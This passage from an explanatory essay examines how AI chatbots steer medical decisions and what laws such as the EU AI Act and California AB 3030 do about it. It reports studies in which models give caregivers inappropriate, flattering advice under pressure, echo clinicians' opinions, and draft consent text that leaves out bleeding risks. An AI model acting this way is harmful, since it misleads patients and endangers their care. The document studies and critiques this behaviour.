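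This is a borderline case of a nudge. The developer added the warnings deliberately, but probably to discourage people from treating themselves rather than to change what doctors in Sichuan prescribe. The patient could see each warning, and many of them gave her good reasons to be careful. She couldn't easily see that the chatbot hardly ever gave such warnings about tests, although tests also cost money and can raise false alarms. If some of the caution protects the company, she is in the same position as the woman whose device prompts her to stand up, partly for her insurer's benefit.

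### Doctors who listen to their patients

The effect also depended on the doctor. After the experiment, the researchers asked doctors whether the medical knowledge that patients bring from elsewhere is helpful. Among doctors who called it very helpful, the link reduced prescriptions by about 10 percentage points and increased tests by about 9. Among the others, prescriptions fell by 3.5 points and testing barely changed.

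Doctors who strongly agreed that patients should closely follow their recommendations were less responsive. Chen and colleagues describe the effects as largely absent among these doctors, but their estimates imply that prescriptions still fell by about 3 points, compared with 7 points for other doctors. The survey came after a month of well-prepared patients, which may have influenced some doctors' answers. The more responsive doctors may also differ from their colleagues in other ways.

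Still, the result is awkward for supporters of shared decision-making, because the doctors who listened most also passed on most of the chatbot's slant. Listening remains useful, since a doctor who hears that a patient would rather avoid antibiotics can ask why. Of the chatbot users who answered the survey, 81% said they had told their doctor they had used it. A doctor who ignores the request may prescribe as before, but won't find out what the patient has misunderstood.

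The doctors didn't change how they treated patients without the link, so they were apparently responding to individual patients rather than changing their general views about antibiotics or tests. Patients elsewhere can probably expect equally varied reactions. In *Navigating the artificial intelligence-informed patient*, a survey of 393 physicians, 40.5% agreed that AI tools have a positive influence on the physician-patient relationship, and 29.2% disagreed.

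### When the doctor asks for a second opinion

Doctors can also bring AI into the consultation, and this has become a sensitive subject. Littrell (2026), in *Six physician groups push back on claims that AI is better informed*, reports that the American Medical Association and five specialty societies objected to the portrayal of AI as smarter than physicians, a day after the US health secretary praised AI second opinions.

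*AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* (Tutella, 2026) describes an experiment, led by Pennsylvania State University, that tested how an AI's second opinion affects a doctor's standing. In the experiment, 135 US adults had an online session about everyday stress with "Dr. Alex", a chatbot playing a human doctor. Dr. Alex recommended cognitive behavioural therapy, a talking treatment that works on habits of thought and behaviour, and offered a second opinion from an AI assistant called CareBot, which either agreed or disagreed.

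Agreement made the recommendation more credible. Disagreement made participants perceive more medical uncertainty and see the doctor as lazier. Both effects appeared only when participants found Dr. Alex human-like, which suggests that real doctors might face something similar, although no real doctors took part. The uncertainty was especially strong among participants who already believed that machines are more accurate and objective than humans.

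An AI's agreement can make a doctor's recommendation more persuasive than it deserves to be. Lopez and colleagues found that AI models often repeat a clinician's view once they have been given it, so a doctor could make almost any recommendation more persuasive by typing it in first and then reporting that the AI agrees. The patient would have no way of knowing that the AI was repeating the doctor's opinion. A doctor who honestly reports that the AI disagreed risks looking lazier than one who never consulted it.

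Two of the researchers suggested different ways to limit the damage. Cheng Chen proposed that the doctor could mention the disagreement implicitly, by saying that a tool has highlighted some points worth exploring together. S. Shyam Sundar recommended pointing out the disagreement and explaining it, for instance by saying that the system's data come mostly from white Western patients.

Sundar's approach is better for the patient because she learns that the AI and her doctor disagreed. Chen's wording is gentler, but it could protect the doctor's credibility by making a conflicting opinion sound like a minor detail. Sundar's approach requires the doctor to know why the AI disagreed, because presenting a plausible guess as the explanation would also mislead the patient.

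### What disclosure costs the doctor

Reports in October 2026 that patients rate doctors lower for disclosing AI use drew on an experiment in *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care* (Reis, Choi and colleagues, 2026). In the experiment, 1,030 US adults saw advertisements for fictitious family doctors. Some participants were told that the practice used AI tools for diagnosis and treatment, and the others that it never did.

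Participants rated doctors who used AI as less warm and less competent. Participants were also less willing to book an appointment or follow the doctor's treatment plan, and more likely to want a second opinion. The effects were modest, with the AI statement accounting for at most about 7% of the variation in any of these answers. They were mostly larger among people under 45, though that comparison wasn't planned in advance. The doctor's own age, sex and race made no clear difference.

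The comparison with doctors who "never" use AI probably exaggerates the penalty, since some people may see a promise to avoid AI as a selling point. An earlier experiment, reported in *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2025), used a fairer baseline. 1,276 US adults saw similar advertisements, but the comparison group's version didn't mention AI. People were still less willing to book with a doctor who used AI, even for administration. Willingness to book averaged 3.61 out of 5 in the comparison group, 3.32 when the doctor used AI for administration and 3.15 when the doctor used it for treatment.

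The pattern also appears outside medicine. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which disclosing AI use lowered trust in the person disclosing it. Doctors may also worry about how their colleagues will judge them. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Physicians using AI face peer skepticism*, 276 clinicians rated physicians who relied mainly on AI as less competent. Physicians who used it only for verification were also rated lower, but by a smaller margin.

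Yet patients say they want to know. *Patients want a say over AI in their care*, from Becker's Physician Leadership, reports a Pew survey of 3,488 US adults in which 72% thought it extremely or very important that providers disclose their use of AI. For diagnoses and scans, 81% thought so. Few patients seem to get this information. AARP, which represents older Americans, found that only 9% of adults aged 50 or over said a provider had ever explained that AI was part of their care, while an American Medical Association survey found that 81% of physicians use AI in their work.

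### Sound advice that patients trust less

Transparency is usually a condition of acceptable influence, so this penalty creates a conflict. Suppose an AI tool helps a doctor find the right treatment. If the doctor discloses this, the patient may trust the recommendation less and refuse a treatment that would have helped her. But if the doctor doesn't, the patient may accept the treatment without knowing something she would have considered important.

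If a doctor doesn't tell a patient that AI was used in her care, the silence is hard to defend as a nudge for her own good, and it would fail Kiener's test if she could fairly resent it. But just saying "We use AI" gives her too little information, since the doctor may have used it only to type up notes.

Physicians often follow bad AI advice, so a patient who trusts a doctor slightly less after learning that the doctor uses AI may be judging the situation well. It matters whether disclosure makes people more suspicious of careless AI use than of careful use, but the advertisements couldn't be used to test this because they didn't describe how well the doctors used their tools.

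Patients also differ in how much they want to hear about their doctor's use of AI. In *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, one patient said of his doctor, "It's his tool, he doesn't need to tell me." Another wanted to know when AI had influenced the doctor's opinion. A doctor could satisfy both by always telling patients when AI affected the recommendation and mentioning other uses only if they ask.

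How the doctor uses AI also affects patients' trust. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues, 2026) asked people in Germany to imagine visits to an eye doctor. In the first experiment, with 489 participants, trust in the doctor's decisions averaged 5.28 out of 7 without AI, 5.37 when AI only highlighted features of the eye images, and 5.00 when it also suggested a diagnosis.

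The second experiment, with 570 participants, varied when the doctor looked at the AI's output. If the doctor examined the images and the output together, a suggested diagnosis lowered trust by 0.64 points compared with highlighting alone. If the doctor formed a judgment before seeing the output, the gap shrank to about 0.18 and was no longer statistically significant. The participants averaged about 25 years old and were mostly women, so older patients with eye disease might react differently.

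This could partly resolve the conflict, because a doctor could judge first, consult the AI afterwards and tell the patient about both steps. But the experiments on clinicians found no clear evidence that judging first makes them more accurate. The routine might therefore reassure a patient even if it did little to protect her from bad AI advice.

### When a relative asks on the patient's behalf

Sometimes another person consults the AI about a patient and decides what to do with the answer, such as a parent asking about a child or a daughter asking about her elderly father. Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues (2026), in *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care*, studied these conversations using 450 invented cases, divided equally among older adults, children and animals.

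Each case had two options: a course of care supported by clinical guidance and an inferior alternative. An AI model played the caregiver, and the model under test played the doctor or vet. In one version, the caregiver asked a neutral question and followed up on the answer. In another, the caregiver asked for the inferior option and kept asking for up to five turns. Another model judged when the advice became inappropriate.

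The table shows how often the model's advice had become inappropriate by the fifth turn in cases where it had first answered the neutral question appropriately.

| Model | Neutral caregiver | Caregiver wanted the inferior option |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.9% | 33.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.2% | 32.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.8% | 44.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.3% | 70.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27.5% | 37.5% |
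| Qwen 3 8B | 40.8% | 74.9% |

Much of the change came after one follow-up, by which point Claude Sonnet 5 had given inappropriate advice in 42% of cases, up from 7% after the caregiver's first message. In one conversation, it offered unnecessary acid-suppressing treatment for an infant who was spitting up, while still stating its clinical objections. The judge rated most of the failures as potentially causing moderate or severe harm.

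The size of the effect is doubtful. Two medical trainees reviewed a sample of the conversations about people and also found more failures when the caregiver wanted the inferior option. But one found an increase of 20 percentage points and the other 17, compared with the AI judge's 47 for the same sample. Real caregivers may also give up sooner than a model instructed to persist.

When a caregiver steers the AI, its answer can make the caregiver's preference look like medical advice. A daughter who finds her father's exercises inconvenient could get the model to accept a weaker plan and then tell him that the AI approved it. She may be exhausted rather than selfish or dishonest, and her worries about what she can manage are relevant to his care. Of the caregiver styles that Mishra and colleagues tested, the one that emphasized practical constraints and requested the inferior option led to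 the most failures in every model.

In 112 cases about older adults, the inferior preference increased failures about as much when an adult child expressed it (33.4 points) as when the patient did (35.4 points), and the difference could easily be due to chance. The moral difference is larger, because a patient who insists on a riskier option may be acting on her own values and will bear the consequences, while a son who insists on it may be substituting his values for hers.

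When a caregiver wanted the inferior option, only 12.6% of the models' replies that first went wrong, and 17.5% of the final replies that stayed appropriate, included a question about the patient's own wishes or a suggestion to check them. An instruction to put the patient's care first helped somewhat. In the cases about children, it reduced Claude Sonnet 5's failure rate from 56.7% to 42.1% when caregivers combined a particular style of persuasion with a request for the inferior option.

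### Whether a later conversation can correct the advice

A clinician has the best chance of correcting an AI's earlier steering if the patient mentions what she has read before a decision is made. *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* reports that patients who had diagnosed themselves with AI rarely sided with it when a doctor disagreed. Most asked for clarification, reconsidered the AI's answer in light of the doctor's explanation or saw another doctor. These findings are self-reported, but they suggest that patients don't necessarily accept a chatbot's advice just because they read it first. Something the AI left out is harder to correct than an open disagreement, because the patient doesn't know to ask about it.

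A consultation may also correct one decision without changing the underlying preference. When Chen and colleagues followed up on the Sichuan patients three to six months later, the difference in prescriptions had disappeared, but visits by patients who had received the link were still 1.6 percentage points more likely to include a test. The evidence for this is weak, and some patients may have kept using other chatbots.

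For some people, the conversation comes too late or never happens. A parent may already have given the child the medicine, or a daughter may have told her father that he doesn't need to see anyone. The Sichuan experiment couldn't detect people whom a chatbot had persuaded not to seek care, because everyone in it had already booked. Having the link didn't make them less likely to attend, which is reassuring about people with appointments. A clinic could phone patients who cancel and ask what they had read, but this would miss people who never booked.

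## Laws and safeguards against manipulation in AI advice

When a chatbot discourages people from booking an appointment, the clinic can't phone them, but a law can still apply to the chatbot. Anyone drafting such a law has to decide which influences to forbid, and philosophers don't agree on this. Legislators have drawn on several philosophical accounts of manipulation and added conditions that an official can check.

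### The EU ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act bans some manipulative AI systems. The ban took effect on 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The original proposal covered only subliminal techniques. The European Parliament pressed to add manipulative and deceptive techniques, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

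The ban covers selling, supplying or using an AI system, but only if all of these conditions hold:

- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques materially distort people's behaviour, or aim to, so that they make a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made.
- The distortion works by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
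- The decision causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* explain how the Commission interprets these conditions. They aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the ban differently.

On the Commission's reading, the condition about techniques covers most of what philosophers have called manipulation. A technique can be subliminal if people don't realise how it influences them, which is close to covert influence. It can be manipulative if they notice it but can't resist it, and deceptive techniques are a form of trickery. Despite the word "purposefully", no human has to intend the manipulation. Citing Carroll and colleagues, the Commission says a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data.

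This reading is so broad that telling patients "90% survive" might count as subliminal, since few patients know how the wording affects them. Whether a system is banned therefore has to depend mostly on the other conditions.

The distortion must be substantial, but officials don't have to prove that a particular patient changed her mind. They can ask whether the technique is likely to affect an average member of the group, or consider the effect on individuals when a system tailors its messages to them. The Commission takes the idea of an average person from EU consumer law, where the Court of Justice has held that even accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts people's decisions. The court has also accepted that an average consumer may have cognitive biases. Both rulings would help a patient who complained about framing.

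According to the Commission, an informed decision requires people to understand their options, the risks and benefits of each, and how the AI system might affect their behaviour. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) recommended a similar definition while the Act was still a draft. Hardly any patients would understand how the system might affect their behaviour, so officials will presumably apply that requirement with some restraint.

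### Applying the ban to a consent text

Suppose a sponsor recruited real patients with the nudged consent text that ChatGPT-5 wrote for Rudra and colleagues, which left out the risks of bleeding and dangerous heart rhythms.

The text almost certainly uses a forbidden technique, because the sponsor told the model to steer readers and the result gives a misleading picture of the drug. The Commission also lists misdirection, or drawing attention to some content so that people overlook the rest. The text's emphasis on intensive monitoring could have this effect.

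If the model had dropped the risks without being instructed to, the sponsor might compare the omission to a hallucination, a false statement that a model generates by accident. The Commission is generally willing to excuse hallucinations when the provider has warned users and built in safeguards, but not when the system is deployed in a sensitive area such as health, where serious harm is likely.

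A patient who doesn't know that the drug can cause bleeding can't make an informed decision about taking it. But the omission may not change what she does. Many people with advanced cancer and no other treatment might join the trial anyway. Leaving out the risk would still wrong them, but it wouldn't distort their behaviour in the Act's sense.

The condition about harm may also not be met. Serious bleeding is a significant harm, but if it affects one participant in 200, a sponsor could deny that it is "reasonably likely". The Commission tells officials to consider how many people a system affects. This supports finding the condition met when a text reaches thousands of patients, but gives less support for a first trial in humans, which usually enrols only a few dozen people.

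The ordinary rules of consent are stricter than the ban because they don't require any harm. The ban mostly adds enforcement, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It also applies to the company that supplied the model, which should take reasonable steps against foreseeable misuse.

### Manipulation for the patient's own good

The Commission explains the ban in Kantian terms, as protecting human dignity against systems that reduce people to "mere tools". But whether the ban applies depends on harm. For example, the Commission considers a therapeutic chatbot lawful under this provision even if it uses subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking, because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it.

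The example is a high-tech version of the nurse who flirted with her patient until he took his heart medicine. Someone who thinks manipulation is wrong because it uses a person's agency against her, or takes a decision away from her, will find this result unsatisfactory. By the same reasoning, a hospital could show only "90% survive" to patients who would benefit from the operation.

The Act's recitals explain its purpose. According to the Commission, recital 29 leaves lawful medical practices unaffected if they follow medical standards and the patient, or her legal representative, has explicitly consented. For example, a therapist could then use subliminal AI techniques in treating a mental illness or in physical rehabilitation.

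This exception seems reasonable for a patient who knows what she has agreed to. It can't cover a manipulative consent text, because it requires valid consent and the text makes the consent defective. Franklin and colleagues also warned about a therapeutic exemption in the 2023 draft, arguing that the European Medicines Agency didn't regulate digital therapies.

They also worried that a ban on distorting behaviour could miss systems that change what people want. For instance, a chatbot might make a patient afraid of medicines in general in January, and she might then refuse a useful drug in June. The Commission partly answers this by including the formation of opinions and beliefs, and by not requiring the harm to follow quickly. But after five months, it would be hard to show that the chatbot caused her refusal.

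In *Manipulation and the AI Act*, Krook (2025) makes a related complaint that a long series of conversations with a therapy chatbot could gradually worsen someone's mental health even if each message seemed insignificant. Krook acknowledges that the Act does cover harm that accumulates, and the Commission gives the example of a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent. Proving such a case would probably require records of months of private conversations.

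### The duty of human oversight

The Act also relies on people to catch problems. Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, developers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and override or stop it. The article also names automation bias and requires developers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of it.

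Making doctors aware of automation bias is a weak remedy, since flawed advice misled even physicians trained to evaluate LLMs. A surgeon who knows about the bias can still miss that a draft omits the death rate. *Automation bias in the AI Act* adds that the Act focuses on developers and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A hospital contributes to the bias, for example, if it gives doctors only two minutes per draft.

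Article 14 does allow better oversight, since it can include measures that the developer builds into the system. The traffic lights that improved physicians' scores in a randomised trial would be an example.

The duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. EU legislators postponed them in 2026, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* confirms that the later date applies to medical devices.

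Even then, Article 14 may not cover many tools that influence patients. Software that analyses scans is a medical device, but a general chatbot that drafts consent forms may not be, and it doesn't fit easily among the stand-alone systems either. When a patient uses a chatbot at home, no one oversees it.

### California's exemption for reviewed messages

California's Assembly Bill 3030, in force since January 2025, requires disclosure when hospitals, clinics and doctors' practices use generative AI to communicate with patients about their clinical information. The message must include a notice that AI generated it and instructions for contacting a human. Messages about appointments and bills don't need the notice.

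The duty does not apply if a licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed the message. This exemption has sensible reasons behind it. It encourages practices to have someone check what they send, and a clinician who approves a message takes responsibility for it. It also spares careful doctors the loss of trust that tends to follow disclosure of AI use.

The evidence on clinicians gives the exemption only limited support. A reviewer may well catch an obvious error, but physicians often miss steering and are susceptible to framing effects themselves. The exemption also removes the notice when the patient has most reason to trust the message, since it comes from her doctor. A narrower exemption could apply only if the reviewer had used an independent checklist of essential facts.

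Disclosure alone wouldn't achieve much, though, because the notice doesn't show what a message leaves out. Krook cites evidence that labelling a system as AI can increase people's trust in it. The law also doesn't cover a doctor who follows a slanted AI recommendation and explains it in her own words, or a chatbot that a patient finds on her own.

### A right not to be manipulated

In his 2025 book on manipulation, Sunstein proposes a right not to be manipulated. As a moral right, it would be broad and apply to governments as well as companies. He is more cautious about the law and would start with practices, such as hidden fees, that use trickery to take people's money or time without their real agreement.

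This caution explains why he can accept an approximate definition. A law against everything that people call manipulation would be too vague for doctors and advertisers to tell whether ordinary persuasion was legal. But people can recognise a hidden fee as a trick without a complete theory of manipulation, so legislators can prohibit the clearest abuses one at a time while philosophers continue to debate the nurse's case.

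In medicine, the right would most obviously protect a patient whose clinic's chatbot signed her up for a paid programme she hadn't knowingly chosen. It could easily extend to the consent text, since exposing someone to a risk of bleeding without her agreement is worse than charging her a hidden fee. The right would do less against open pressure, which involves no trickery, or against a hospital that words a risk reassuringly because it wants the patient to get well.

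Sunstein's approach can also deal with small losses, which the ban in the EU's AI Act can't. The Commission points out that EU consumer law doesn't require significant harm, so a private clinic might break consumer law with a web page that the AI Act permits.

### Neutrality as the default

Rudra and colleagues want to prevent slanted consent texts before a patient reads them. TU Braunschweig lists five safeguards:

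- Models communicate neutrally by default.
- Formal rules govern the prompts, and prohibit framing that is meant to recruit people.
- Independent reviewers examine how the model has been tuned.
- Ethics committees document the prompts, outputs and safeguards, so that others can audit them.
- Researchers map out explicitly which interventions are permissible.

Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, thinks defenders of nudging exaggerate the objection that no presentation is completely neutral because one fact has to come first. Researchers have had to work hard to find framing effects that are both reliable and large. For many choices, plenty of equivalent wordings lead to much the same decisions, so steering people is avoidable in those cases.

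This reply works poorly for survival and death rates, because the choice between them can make a large difference. But a text can give both rates, and their order mattered little in the Japanese study of resuscitation decisions. A hospital could similarly test its own texts by showing volunteers several versions and checking whether their decisions differ. The wording would then count as neutral if it didn't noticeably push people in either direction, which is an achievable standard.

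Whether neutrality is the right aim depends on the decision. It suits a first trial in humans, where the sponsor needs volunteers and the volunteers may gain nothing medically. But a patient choosing between treatments may want a recommendation, and a strictly neutral tool would not give her one. The fifth safeguard could permit open recommendations for treatment choices but not for trial recruitment. It could also permit plainer language, which helps people who would otherwise give up on a long leaflet.

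These safeguards are the most direct response to an operator who tells a model to steer people. They work less well once the model is answering questions, because an ethics committee can approve a prompt and read a sample of replies but can't read every conversation.

### Asking questions instead of steering

Koralus would rather change the purpose of AI systems. He fears that AI could extend nudging to almost every decision people make, and that personalised nudges would be especially hard to challenge because no two people would see the same thing. He proposes that AI systems behave more like a good philosophy tutor, who asks students important questions and lets them reach their own conclusions.

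He argues that a question can change your mind without making the new view any less your own. This depends on whether your judgment is in what he calls erotetic equilibrium (from the Greek for questioning), meaning that it would hold up if you considered a suitable range of questions. A patient inclined to have an operation might be asked, "What would happen if you waited six months?" If she changes her mind after thinking about it, she does so for a reason she recognises.

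Questions can also be manipulative, as Koralus acknowledges. A hungry customer in a hurry might choose dinner badly because a delivery app asks whether he has seen today's most popular dishes. The medical equivalent might be, "Have you thought about how your children would cope without you?" One patient might find this a helpful reminder, while another might feel she is no longer allowed to refuse treatment.

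Koralus therefore adds that the system must be trying to help the person reach a judgment that would survive questioning. This is hard to verify, as is Klenk's requirement that an influencer choose a method because it reveals reasons. One practical check would be whether the system asks equally difficult questions of patients leaning towards the operation and those leaning against it.

Questions don't supply missing facts either. A patient could discuss her values with an AI system for an hour without learning that the drug can cause bleeding. Koralus would address this by giving the system a shared set of questions that a community considers important and keeps revising. If doctors and patients wrote such a set for clinical trials, it would surely include "What are the most serious side effects?"

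So far this is a design argument without much evidence. Koralus cites a study in which conversations with AI lastingly reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, but the AI argued against the theories, so the study didn't test whether questions alone would work. A patient who is ill and tired may also prefer an answer over another question. Koralus wants to limit this burden and thinks people needn't consider every question that could be relevant.

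### Four messages

The table applies each measure to four messages. The first is the trial text with the risk of bleeding left out. The second gives only "90% survive" because the hospital sincerely thinks the operation is best. In the third, a chatbot openly guilt-trips a patient by telling her that she is letting her family down by refusing treatment. In the fourth, a model recommends one of two equally suitable drugs because of an advertisement.

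| Measure | Omitted risk | Well-meant framing | Open guilt trip | Advertised drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban | Probably catches it, if harm is likely enough | Probably misses it: no significant harm | Catches it only if she can't resist and comes to significant harm | Probably misses it: both drugs are suitable |
| Human oversight | Catches it if a clinician remembers the risk | Often misses it | Catches it if a clinician sees the message | Usually misses it |
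| California's notice | Reveals the AI, not the omission | Reveals the AI, not the framing | Reveals the AI, but the pressure remains | Reveals the AI, not the advertisement |
| Sunstein's right | Catches it if the law covers bodily risks | Probably misses it | Probably misses it: no trickery | Could catch it if she pays more as a result |
| Neutrality rules | Catch it | Catch it | Catch it if reviewers see the conversation | Miss it unless they cover everything the model reads |
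| Question-asking | Catches it if the questions cover side effects | Catches it if she asks how many die | May miss it: a question can carry the same pressure | Catches it if she asks about alternatives and gets a fair answer |

The advertised drug is the hardest case for all of these laws and safeguards, because the recommendation looks sound on its own. Someone can detect the advertisement's influence only by running the same cases with and without it, as the Mount Sinai researchers did. A hospital could ask for that test before it buys a system, and repeat it whenever the supplier changes the model or the material it uses.
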